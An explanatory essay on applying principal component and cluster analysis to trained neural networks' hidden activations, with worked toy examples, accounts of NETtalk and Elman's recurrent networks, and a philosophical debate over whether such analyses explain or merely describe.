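# Principal component and cluster analysis of trained neural networks: explanation or description?

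## What do principal component and cluster analysis do to a network's activations?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and cluster analysis are statistical methods that reduce a large table of numbers to something a person can look at. *Principal component analysis*, a review by Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), traces PCA to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, and anthropologists and psychologists were sorting their data into clusters by the 1930s. Since the 1980s, researchers have also applied these methods to artificial neural networks. They train a network, record the numbers it computes internally for many inputs, reduce the record to a few directions or groups, and look for a meaning in the result. Statements such as "the network separates vowels from consonants" or "the model has an axis for truth" can come from this work.

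### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units that each output a single number. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A linear unit outputs the sum unchanged. Many networks instead use an S-shaped function, which stays near 0 for very negative sums and approaches 1 for large positive ones. The units are arranged in layers. The input layer receives the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layer in between is a hidden layer.

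*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that turns English spelling into speech sounds. Its 203 input units encode a window of seven letters. They feed a hidden layer of 80 units, which feeds 26 output units that represent features such as voicing, stress and the place in the mouth where a sound forms. The network must produce the sound of the middle letter. The text then moves along by one letter, and the network repeats the calculation.

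The weights begin as small random numbers. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct pronunciation, calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. This is called back-propagation because the calculation runs from the output layer back towards the input. After many passes through 1,000 common words, the 80-unit network chose the right sound 95% of the time, although nobody had written a rule for when "c" is soft. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

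It is hard to understand a network by reading its weights, even when there are only 18,629 of them, as in NETtalk. A weight means little unless you know what the units at both of its ends do, and that depends on other weights. Very different weights can also do the same job. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting points and got completely different patterns of weights. They could work out what some of the hidden units did, but they could not find units in different networks that had the same function.

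The exact values of the weights don't matter much either. NETtalk's weights had an average magnitude of 0.8, and when Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to each one, performance hardly changed.

Examining units one at a time is somewhat more informative, but still limited. About a fifth of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Barez and colleagues call such units polysemantic, and cite how common they are in modern networks as a reason to study the whole layer at once.

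### From a trained network to a table of numbers

For each input, the outputs of the 80 hidden units form a list of 80 numbers, called the activation vector. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has 80 dimensions, one per unit. In a network like NETtalk, where everything passes through one hidden layer, the output depends only on the position of this point, so two inputs with the same point produce the same output.

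That is why we might expect the arrangement of the points to be informative. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria discusses a later relative of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. Bullinaria argues that because the output weights pick out different regions of activation space for different sounds, knowing how the points lie relative to one another should help us understand how the network operates. Nobody can picture 300 dimensions, so the analyst needs a summary. The usual procedure has five steps.

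1. Choose a set of inputs. Bullinaria's network had learned 2,998 words of one syllable, and since each letter of each word takes its turn in the middle of the window, they supply 12,744 inputs.
2. Run the trained network on each input, with the weights fixed, and record the activation vector. The result is a table with one row per input and one column per unit.
3. Centre the table, by subtracting from each column its own mean. The cloud of points now has its midpoint at the origin. PCA depends on this step. Clustering by ordinary distance does not, because moving the whole cloud leaves the distances within it unchanged.
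4. Compute the principal components or the clusters.
5. Label the result. The analyst looks up which inputs lie at the two ends of a component, or which ones share a cluster, and gives it a name.

The analyst supplies the name. The arithmetic in the fourth step uses only the activation vectors and doesn't refer to vowels or truth.

### Principal components

Suppose that the table has *n* rows (inputs) and *p* columns (units). Write *h*ₐᵢ for the output of unit *i* on input *a*, and *m*ᵢ for that unit's mean output. The covariance matrix *C* is a square table with *p* rows and *p* columns, whose entries are

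*C*ᵢⱼ = (1/*n*) Σₐ (*h*ₐᵢ − *m*ᵢ)(*h*ₐⱼ − *m*ⱼ)

On the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, stand the variances of the single units: how widely each one's output ranges over the inputs. The other entries are covariances. A covariance is positive if two units tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if there is no linear relation between them. (Many statisticians divide by *n* − 1 rather than *n*. This changes the size of all the entries by the same factor and makes no difference to the components or their shares.)

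PCA starts by asking in which direction the cloud of points is most spread out. Take a direction *v*, written as a column of *p* numbers and scaled to length 1. If the analyst projects every centred point onto it, the variance of the projections is *v*ᵀ*Cv*. Jolliffe and Cadima derive the maximum in the standard way. Keeping the length fixed means maximising *v*ᵀ*Cv* − λ(*v*ᵀ*v* − 1), and setting the derivative to zero gives

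*Cv* = λ*v*

So the direction has to be an eigenvector of *C*, which is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Its eigenvalue, λ, equals the variance of the points along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. Each later component, up to the *p*th, is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

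Together the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the units' variances, so each component accounts for a definite share of the total. The variance explained by component *k* is

λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)

and the shares of several components simply add up. How many to keep is up to the analyst. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, "if subjective", cut-off, and note that people who want a plot often keep two or three components whatever the percentage.

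That percentage varies widely between datasets. Jolliffe and Cadima's example uses 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first component carries 78.8% of the variance and the second 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot loses very little. All nine measurements enter the first component with the same sign, so Jolliffe and Cadima interpret it as overall size. The second contrasts the lengths with the heights and widths, and they interpret it as an aspect of shape. In Bullinaria's reading network, the first three components carry only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7%, so a plot of the first two would leave out more than four fifths of the variance.

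### Clusters and trees

Cluster analysis sorts points into groups whose members are closer to one another than to the rest, so it needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each unit's activation.

The most common form of hierarchical clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one is left. Once a cluster has more than one member, the analyst also needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring its distance from other clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members of the two clusters, complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. The output is a tree in which the height of each fork is the distance at which two branches joined.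 Cutting the tree at a given height gives a definite set of clusters. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used Euclidean distance and complete linkage for NETtalk.

The k-means method divides the points into a number of clusters, *k*, that the analyst chooses in advance, and it produces no tree. The program places *k* centres, often at randomly chosen points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres. The procedure always stops, but the result may not have the smallest possible sum.

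### An example with two units

Suppose a network's inputs differ in just two features, X and Y, each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The network has two linear hidden units. Unit 1 has a weight of 3 on X and 0 on Y, and unit 2 has a weight of 0 on X and 1 on Y.

| Input | X | Y | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | present | 3 | 1 |
| B | present | absent | 3 | −1 |
| C | absent | present | −3 | 1 |
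| D | absent | absent | −3 | −1 |

Both columns have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. The variance of unit 1 is (9 + 9 + 9 + 9)/4 = 9 and that of unit 2 is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Their covariance is (3 − 3 − 3 + 3)/4 = 0. The covariance matrix therefore has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (9, 0), a vector in the same direction but nine times as long. So (1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9, and likewise (0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The first component runs along unit 1 and carries 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. An analyst who looks up the inputs finds A and B at one end and C and D at the other, and labels the component "X". Which end is positive is arbitrary, because (−1, 0) also satisfies the equation.

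Clustering gives the same result. A and B are 2 apart, as are C and D. A and C are 6 apart, as are B and D, and the diagonal pairs are √40, or about 6.3, apart. Clustering first joins A with B and C with D, both at height 2. The two pairs then join at height 6 under single linkage, 6.3 under complete linkage and about 6.2 under average linkage. Under all three rules, the top fork of the tree divides the inputs by X.

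With k-means and *k* = 2, the best solution is also the division by X, with a sum of squared distances of 4. But if the two centres start at A and B, C is nearer to A and D is nearer to B, so the centres move to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and stay there. This divides the inputs by Y, with a sum of 36. Two of the six possible pairs of starting points end this way, which is why analysts run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest sum.

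In this example each component coincides with a unit, which rarely happens in real networks. If unit 1 instead has weights of about 2.12 on X and −0.71 on Y, and unit 2 has weights of 2.12 and 0.71, both units respond to both features. The activation vectors become roughly (1.4, 2.8), (2.8, 1.4), (−2.8, −1.4) and (−1.4, −2.8), and the covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are still 9 and 1. The first component now lies halfway between the two units' axes, but it still separates the inputs by X and accounts for 90% of the variance. The new weights rotate the activation vectors by 45 degrees, which preserves the distances between them, so cluster analysis produces the same tree.

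This is the main appeal of both methods to anyone who has given up on interpreting weights. It also shows one way that networks whose weights have nothing in common can produce the same tree. NETtalk's units are nonlinear, so exact rotations of this kind are generally not possible in it, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg found the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail, in all three of their networks.

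### What the analyst decides

The same four points can give other summaries, because the analyst makes several choices before any component or cluster appears.

The analyst first chooses the inputs, and this choice can change the results even when the network stays the same. Suppose the analyst presents 100 inputs, and X is present in only two of them. Y is present in one of those two and in half of the other 98. The variance of unit 1 falls from 9 to about 0.7, while that of unit 2 stays at 1, so the first component now follows Y and accounts for 59% of the variance. The best k-means solution for two clusters also switches to Y. The hierarchical tree still splits by X, since the distances between the points have not changed. In the transformers behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation vector at every layer, so the analyst also has to choose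 which tokens and layers to record.

Averaging activation vectors can change how much of the variance each variable accounts for. If the analyst averages the example's vectors over Y, the remaining points are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and X accounts for 100% of the variance. Averaging over X leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and Y accounts for all of it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg wanted to test whether the correspondences between letters and sounds organised NETtalk's hidden layer, so they averaged the activation vectors for each correspondence and clustered the 79 averages. This removed any differences between inputs with the same correspondence before the clustering began. Bullinaria also began with averages, using 65 instead of the 12,744 individual points, but then put a sample of individual words into a tree with the averages. For words with the letter "o", the averages seemed to lie closer to each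 other than to the words they represented, which makes such an average a poor guide to any particular word.

Scaling matters just as much. An analyst can standardise the data by dividing each column by its standard deviation, which gives every unit a variance of 1. Jolliffe and Cadima recommend this when the columns have different units of measurement, such as centimetres and kilograms, but warn that the components of standardised data have no direct relation to those of the raw data. Hidden units have no units of measurement, so there is a fair argument for not standardising them, but the analyst still has to choose. In the example, standardising turns the rectangle into a square with corners at (±1, ±1). Each component then carries 50% of the variance, any two perpendicular directions serve equally well as components, and the first join in the tree depends on how the program breaks a four-way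 tie. X had the leading role only because unit 1 had the wider range.

The choice of distance measure sometimes makes little difference. Bullinaria got a similar tree for the 65 averages after replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of the absolute differences on each unit.

The number of clusters is harder to choose, because the lowest possible sum of squared distances keeps falling as *k* rises until every distinct point has its own centre. In the example, the sum is 4 with two clusters, 2 with three and 0 with four. With three clusters, the best k-means solution keeps one pair whole and splits the other by Y. This grouping corresponds to no feature of the inputs, though an analyst who looked for an interpretation could probably find one.

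### Grouping inputs and grouping units

The analyses so far have grouped the rows of the table, showing which inputs the network places close together in activation space. We can also cluster the columns, which groups units that have similar patterns of output across the inputs.

If we add a third unit to the example that outputs 1 when X is present and −1 when it is absent, its outputs across inputs A to D are (1, 1, −1, −1). Unit 1's outputs are (3, 3, −3, −3) and unit 2's are (1, −1, 1, −1). Clustering by correlation would pair the third unit with unit 1, because their outputs are perfectly correlated. Clustering by Euclidean distance would pair it with unit 2, which follows Y, because it is about 2.8 away from unit 2 and 4 away from unit 1. Adding the third unit doesn't change the clusters of inputs.

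Published descriptions do not always distinguish clustering inputs from clustering hidden units. The caption of NETtalk's tree contains the phrase "hierarchical clustering of hidden units", but the leaves are letter-to-sound correspondences, so the tree groups averaged inputs. Sejnowski and Rosenberg still concluded that a network's stable properties are found in "functional groupings of cells". They may be right, but the tree can't show which units belong to such a grouping. They would have needed to cluster the columns, which correspond to units, to identify them.

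Suppose the analyst has chosen sensible inputs, avoided averaging that determines the result in advance, used the right rows or columns, and found a label that fits. For the two-unit network, the analysis then correctly shows that the inputs fall into two groups according to X, and that X accounts for 90% of the variance in the activations. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as "descriptive, rather than inferential", and the analysis does describe the activations. But it doesn't use the weights that lead from the hidden units to the output, and with suitable weights there, the output could depend on Y alone. The analysis may therefore show only how the activations are spread out, not how the network produces its output.

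## What did the first analyses find in trained networks?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had good reason to think that NETtalk had learned something more general than a list of words. Its weights tolerate so much noise that about 4 bits are enough to specify each one, so the whole 80-unit network takes up roughly 80,000 bits. The dictionary they used, with 20,012 words and their pronunciations, takes up nearly 2,000,000. After training on only the 1,000 most common words, a larger network with 120 hidden units got 77% of the sounds in that dictionary right. The networks must have picked up regularities in English spelling, and the hidden layer was the obvious place to look for them.

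### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk's tree had one leaf for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" pronounced as "k". Its most important division separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowels then grouped first by letter, so the sounds of "a" tended to lie near one another, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. All three networks trained from different starting weights shared this hierarchy. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, also applied factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, and again found that the major distinction was between vowels and consonants.

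The network's behaviour fits the tree. Early in its training on 1,024 words of a child's speech, NETtalk gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, and the result sounded like babbling. Once trained, it rarely confused a vowel with a consonant. It more often confused similar sounds, such as the "th" sounds in "thesis" and "these".

The result attracted a lot of attention. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, says this was because nobody had given the network these distinctions in advance. Cluster analysis soon became a standard tool for connectionists, the researchers who model the mind with neural networks. For example, Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, studied a later reading network in a similar way.

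NETtalk, though, was partly given the distinction between vowels and consonants. The input does not mark it, since each letter has its own unit and "a" is no more like "e" than like "b". But the network also learned from the correct answers, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg list the coding of these in an appendix. Three of the 26 output units stand for vowel height (high, medium or low). Another five encode stress and syllable boundaries, with vowels receiving a level of stress and other letters an arrow that points towards the stressed part of the word. No unit stands for "vowel" as such, but the network could not produce the right outputs without treating vowels and consonants differently.

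That makes the split between vowels and consonants at the top of the tree less surprising. If their outputs have to differ, the hidden activations that produce them have to differ too. But the difference didn't have to be large enough to become the main division, and the target code doesn't explain why vowels grouped by letter, since the targets describe only sounds. Still, showing that a network can find categories by itself required a task whose targets didn't encode those categories.

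### Nouns and verbs in a network that predicts words

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, used such a task in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), training a network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The correct answer at each step was the word that came next, so no one had to label anything.

To predict words, a network needs some memory of what came before. Elman's network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, plus 150 "context units" that stored a copy of the hidden layer's activation vector from the previous step. At each step, the hidden layer received this copy along with the current word. Since the previous vector depended on the one before it, the hidden layer could retain information about words from several steps back. Elman calls this a simple recurrent network.

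A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words by filling in templates from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. For example, the template "human, verb of eating, food" gives sentences like "woman eat sandwich". Elman then joined the sentences into a single stream of 27,354 words, without marking the boundaries between them.

Each word had its own input unit, which was 1 when the word was present and 0 otherwise. The input vectors for any two words were therefore √2 apart. "Woman" was no closer to "girl" than to "smash", and a tree built from the input vectors would have had no groups.

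The network went through the stream six times. It could not have learned to predict every word correctly, because many different words can follow a word such as "woman". So Elman calculated how often each word followed each sentence opening in the corpus, and compared these frequencies with the network's outputs. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. This suggests the network had learned fairly well which words were likely to come next.

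Elman then recorded the hidden activation vector at every word of the stream, averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages. The tree had the following structure:

- **Verbs** split into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do.
- **Animate nouns** split into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones (such as "lion" and "dragon") and small ones (such as "mouse" and "cat").
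- **Inanimate nouns** split into food, breakable things (such as "plate" and "glass") and a remainder that included "book" and "rock".

Training might lead to this because "woman" and "girl" fill the same slots in the templates. The same words follow them at about the same rates, so the network should give nearly the same output after either one. The simplest way to do this is to give the two words similar hidden vectors, although the output weights can also turn distant vectors into the same output. The tree shows that in this network the two words' vectors did end up close together.

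The categories reflect only where words occur. Elman says that the network has no access to the words' content, so nothing connects "dragon" to any fact about dragons except that dragons in this corpus eat people and smash plates. He quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared the task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

### Could the averaging have produced the categories?

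Elman warns in his footnotes, crediting Tony Plate, that the tree could group words by category even if the network had learned nothing. A hidden vector depends on the preceding words as well as the current one. Words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so averaging each word's hidden vectors over all its contexts will produce similar averages for words in the same category.

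Elman responded by clustering all the individual vectors without averaging them. The full tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part was the same as before and that no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging, but it doesn't fully rule out the possibility that the categories appear without learning, since Elman did not report a tree for a network with random weights.

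Another experiment in the paper shows how much the context contributes. Elman replaced "man" everywhere with "zog", a word whose input pattern the trained network had never received. He ran 10,000 new sentences through the network with its weights frozen and clustered the averages again. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, next to "woman", "girl" and "boy".

Elman compares this to a person guessing a new word's meaning from its place in a sentence, which seems fair up to a point. But the network had never been trained on the input for "zog", so the activations carried over from the preceding words must have been mainly responsible for placing it among the words for humans. The experiment therefore supports Elman's view that these vectors represent words in context. It also gives some support to Plate's worry, because context alone can place an averaged vector in the right category.

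Within the branch for "boy", the individual vectors for occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, and so did those for occurrences at the end. The branch for "girl" was arranged the same way. Elman took this as a sign that the network could represent both the general word and its particular uses, without a separate label for each use.

### Why Elman moved from trees to principal components

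By the end of the 1990 paper, Elman was already dissatisfied with cluster trees. A tree shows which hidden states resemble one another, but not the order in which they occur. This is a serious omission for a network that reads a sentence word by word, because a state may matter mainly for what it allows to happen next.

His next network was trained on a problem in which order was essential. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Here "feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary" and "chases", which agree with each other, come in between. The network had 70 hidden units and again had to predict the next word. As before, the input did not indicate whether a word was a noun or a verb, or singular or plural.

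The network failed to learn the task when Elman trained it on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with 10,000 simple sentences and then used three more sets, in which 25%, 50% and finally 75% of the sentences contained relative clauses. On new sentences, the average cosine between its outputs and the true frequencies was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" and did not predict an object for "chases", whose object had already appeared.

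Elman wanted to watch the hidden layer as this happened. He used PCA to plot the network's position after each word along one or two components, instead of in all 70 dimensions, so that each sentence traced a path.

His clearest example uses two sentences that differ in the number of the first noun:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | boy | who | boys | chase | chases | boy |
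| Plural subject | boys | who | boys | chase | chase | boy |
| Paths along component 2 | apart | apart | apart | apart | converge | together |

Neither sentence appeared in the network's training data. Elman plotted the network's position along the second principal component at each word. The two paths separate at the first word and stay apart throughout "who boys chase", although these words are the same in both sentences. They come together at the main verb, after which it no longer matters whether the subject was singular or plural. In the shorter pair "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths also separate at the first word, but they can converge sooner because the main verb comes second.

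Some of this has to be true of any network that does the task. After "who boys chase", the network can predict the right verb form only from what its hidden layer retains of the first word. If its predictions differ correctly between the two sentences, its hidden states must differ too. PCA also shows that at least part of the difference lies along a single direction, and that it lasts as long as the task requires and then disappears. This timing is fairly good evidence that component 2 has something to do with agreement.

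But this doesn't prove that the network uses component 2 to choose the verb. Some of the other 69 components could carry the same information, and the output weights might rely on those. Elman did not move the network's state along component 2 to see whether the predicted verb changed.

### What the other components showed

Elman also found that, in the plane of components 1 and 3, subject nouns lay in a different region from object nouns, and verbs lay in different places depending on whether they took an object. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs.

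For relative clauses, Elman plotted component 1 against component 11. A simple sentence such as "boy chases boy" traced a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced roughly the same path, shifted to the left and slightly downwards, and a clause inside that clause shifted it further. So the path's position gave some indication of how deeply a clause was embedded. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels. He reports that this affected the network's predictions most for sentences with a clause in the middle, where correct agreement depends on keeping track of the levels.

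Elman chose his components by looking through the plots, and with 70 components, some will probably separate almost any pair of sentences, so the choice of component 11 deserves some caution. But he found the same path for all sentences with the same grammatical form, which would be odd if the plot had separated his sentences only by chance. The example also shows that a component's variance is a poor guide to its grammatical interest. An analyst who kept only the first two or three components would have missed both the separation of nouns from verbs on component 4 and the shift along component 11.

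Elman himself mentions another limitation of PCA. It finds linear directions, but later layers may combine the components nonlinearly, so the plots "may give an incomplete picture of the actual computation".

### What the authors concluded

All three papers claim both that the network's hidden states are organised in a certain way and that the network uses that organisation to do its task. The second claim is much stronger, and the papers sometimes move from one to the other within a few sentences.

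Sejnowski and Rosenberg write that patterns of activity in different networks "served the same function, such as distinguishing vowels and consonants". The trees show that the hidden activations for vowels and consonants differ in all three networks. Saying that the patterns serve a function adds the claim that the output layer uses this difference. That is very likely for vowels and consonants, because the targets require it and the trained network rarely confuses them, but there is no comparable evidence for the finer branches.

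Elman's 1990 paper mostly describes how the hidden vectors are organised. The tree and the network's accurate predictions support his claim that these vectors "reflect facts about the possible sequential ordering of the inputs". But he also writes that the network "has discovered" categories of words and "infers" that large animals form a class. Taken literally, these verbs imply that the network uses the categories to make its predictions, which the tree can't establish.

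In the abstract of his 1991 paper, Elman goes further and says PCA reveals that the network "solves the task by developing complex distributed representations" of grammatical relations and structure. He also describes the analysis as a way of "directly inspecting the internal mechanism which generates the behavior". Both claims are about how the network works, but the evidence for them is recorded states and correct predictions.

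Elman observed that when a sentence contained two successive relative clauses, the network's hidden states distinguished the first from the second, though the prediction task did not require this. So a distinction can be visible in the hidden layer without being needed for the output.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had found something similar in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained Elman's type of network on strings of symbols from a finite-state grammar, which is a set of nodes joined by labelled arrows. A string is grammatical if it follows the arrows from the start to an end point, and knowing the current node is enough to predict the next symbol. Cluster analysis showed that the hidden states also carried information about the path the network had taken to reach that node.

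In a later account of this work, McClelland and his colleagues report that when the network had a minimal number of hidden units, its activation patterns came to correspond to the nodes of the grammar. This looks ideal for cluster analysis, since each node would have its own cluster. They add that a network can also recognise the grammar's strings perfectly without this correspondence. We therefore can't infer from perfect performance that the hidden states fall into the expected groups, and finding those groups doesn't show that the network needed them to perform the task.

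Interpretations of the early results differed widely. According to Thornton, the philosopher Andy Clark considered a fully interpreted cluster analysis the closest thing in connectionism to a competence theory, which describes the abstract structure of a solution without specifying how the system carries it out. Thornton was more sceptical, because Steven Finch and Nick Chater had obtained similar cluster trees from the statistics of ordinary English text, without using a neural network.

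## Why have some philosophers held that clusters explain, and others denied it?

Clark compared a fully interpreted cluster analysis to a competence theory, the standard example of which is a grammar of English. A grammar gives the rules that English sentences follow, but doesn't explain how a speaker's brain follows them. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, notes that a competence theory can specify much more than which output belongs to which input.

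### Training first, theory afterwards

Classical cognitive science begins with a theory of thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules, then looks for a mechanism that could carry it out. In *Associative Engines* (1993), Clark recommends the opposite order. As Green (1994) describes the method in a review of the book, the researcher assumes no abstract principles and trains a network until it reproduces the behaviour of interest. The researcher then uses cluster analysis and PCA to work back from the trained network to the principles that describe its performance.

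Classical and connectionist researchers also disagree about how a grammar relates to the processing it describes. Classical researchers expect a system to behave grammatically because it contains the grammar, in explicit or tacit form. On the standard connectionist view, which Clark attributes to Paul Smolensky, a grammar describes only an idealised part of what a network does, and knowledge of the grammar does not produce the behaviour. For example, the rule that a verb agrees with its subject fits many of the predictions made by Elman's network, but the fit gets worse when relative clauses are nested too deeply.

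Clark's order of work also suggests an answer to the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who objected in 1991 that a working network is not yet a theory. A researcher who trains a network to read aloud has two systems that can do so, the person and the network, and may understand neither. Clark can agree, because on his account the theory is what the analyst extracts from the network after training. But if the tree describes the hidden states without showing how the network gets from letters to sounds, the researcher still has no theory of the network, let alone of the person.

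According to Green, Clark himself warns against treating the statistical analyses as the "real" explanation, because they miss important facts about the network's dynamics. Green agrees, and adds that a researcher who claims to assume no abstract principles has still assumed that the bottom level is a connectionist network. Green sees no reason to grant this unless one is already a partisan of connectionism.

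### One description for many mechanisms

Another of Clark's arguments better supports the view that cluster analysis explains. In *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), he was answering philosophers who thought that connectionism leads to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. He replied that a good higher-level description may group physically quite different mechanisms. Such a description is legitimate, he argued, if the grouping is interesting and useful, even if it doesn't pick out a separate state inside each mechanism.

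The three NETtalk networks seem to be such a case, because an analyst who described them weight by weight would miss the hierarchy they share.

Green reports that Clark compares explanations that cite beliefs with the statement that a match lit because someone struck it. The statement leaves out the chemistry of combustion, but we learn from it that the match would not have lit otherwise. A cluster could explain in the same way if the network would have given a different output had its hidden state been in another cluster. We can't learn whether this is so from a cluster tree, which shows only where the states were.

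In *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, van Gelder (1991) defends Elman's plots of sentences as paths in a similar way. He says that scientists often explain a system by showing how its overall state changes, without mentioning its parts. One could explain a car engine partly through its temperature and revolutions per minute, although neither is a part of the engine. Van Gelder considers such explanations genuine, even though they do not directly describe the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and he counts Elman's use of PCA as an example.

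Van Gelder's standard example, a pendulum, shows what such an explanation needs. A pendulum's position and velocity together determine what it will do next, but its position alone is not enough, because at the lowest point of its swing it may be moving either way. Elman's plots show only one or two of the network's 70 components at a time, and the network's next state may depend on the others. Van Gelder claims only that a series of these plots gives "at least a glimmer" of understanding, which seems about right.

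### Clusters as vehicles of content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea goes further than Clark or van Gelder. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he argues that clusters in the hidden layer are a network's vehicles of content, the physical states that carry the meaning of its representations. He defends the proposal again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

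Shea accepts that there is a sense in which we already understand a trained network completely. Its architecture, its weights and the function that each unit computes determine its response to every input. But this description fits only one network, and another network that does the same task equally well will have different weights. He therefore looks for a description that meets four requirements:

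1. It abstracts away from particular weights and activation vectors.
2. It captures some property of the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
3. It can apply to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It helps to explain how the network responds correctly to inputs outside its training set.

Many researchers had instead interpreted each hidden unit as representing some feature of the input, and the whole activation vector as a combination of those features. Shea thinks this fails the third and fourth requirements. The features that fit single units are usually complicated, often several alternatives joined by "or", and they rarely match from one network to the next. Adding a unit would also change the meaning of every activation vector. Units with random weights also respond to some inputs more than others, so the same reasoning would give meaning to the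 states of an untrained network.

Clusters do better on the first and third requirements. Two networks can group the same inputs together even if their weights and numbers of hidden units differ. The second requirement, that a cluster affect what the network does next, is harder to meet.

### Does the next layer treat nearby points alike?

Shea argues that clusters do matter because of how a network computes each layer from the one before. The next layer multiplies every activation vector by the same fixed weights, so two nearby vectors go through the same calculation with similar starting values. The network is trained to bring together, at the output, all the inputs that need the same answer, and bringing them together in the hidden layer can help it do this. Shea acknowledges that the weights may also draw distant points together, but he holds that only nearness ensures similar treatment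 whatever the weights are.

How near two points have to be depends on the weights, however. Suppose that an output unit passes its weighted sum *z* through the common S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Write *w* for the list of weights leading to this unit, and *h* and *h*′ for two hidden activation vectors. The unit's two outputs can then differ by at most

¼ ‖*w*‖ ‖*h* − *h*′‖

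where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the weights are small, nearby points are sure to get similar outputs. If the weights are large, the limit can exceed 1, which is the whole range of the output, and then it guarantees nothing.

The four inputs of the two-unit example show the difference. A and B, in which X is present, form one cluster, and C and D form the other. The table gives the output for three sets of readout weights, the weights from the hidden units to the output unit.

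| Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Output for A | Output for B | Output for C | Output for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the weights in the top row, the clusters predict the output perfectly. With the weights in the bottom row, A and B get opposite outputs even though they share a cluster. A and C get the same output even though they are 6 apart. To be sure that two outputs are within 0.1 of each other, we would need points no more than 0.04 apart. The hidden layer, its tree and its principal components are the same in all three rows.

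Shea's guarantee is supposed to hold whatever the weights are, but we need to know about the particular weights of a trained network. He largely concedes this by proposing a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. For each point in activation space, the analyst measures how much a small movement changes the next layer's response. The analyst then marks boundaries where the change exceeds a threshold, and adjusts the threshold until there are roughly as many regions as clusters. Clusters in the same region are candidates for merging, and a cluster that straddles a boundary is a candidate for splitting.

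This gives the right answer for the bottom row of the table. The output there is most sensitive where unit 2 is near 0 and hardly changes near 1 or −1, so the boundary runs between A and B and between C and D. The analyst would split both clusters, then group A with C and B with D, as the network does.

Shea says that the basic proposal stands without this refinement, but the example suggests that the refinement is essential, at least wherever the readout is steep. It also changes the theory a good deal, because the regions now depend on the readout and the clusters are only a first guess at them. Shea adds that the analyst should consider the clusters' likely meanings when merging and splitting them, so that each gets a fairly simple meaning. But if the analyst chooses the boundaries partly to produce simple meanings, finding simple meanings is weaker evidence that the network uses them.

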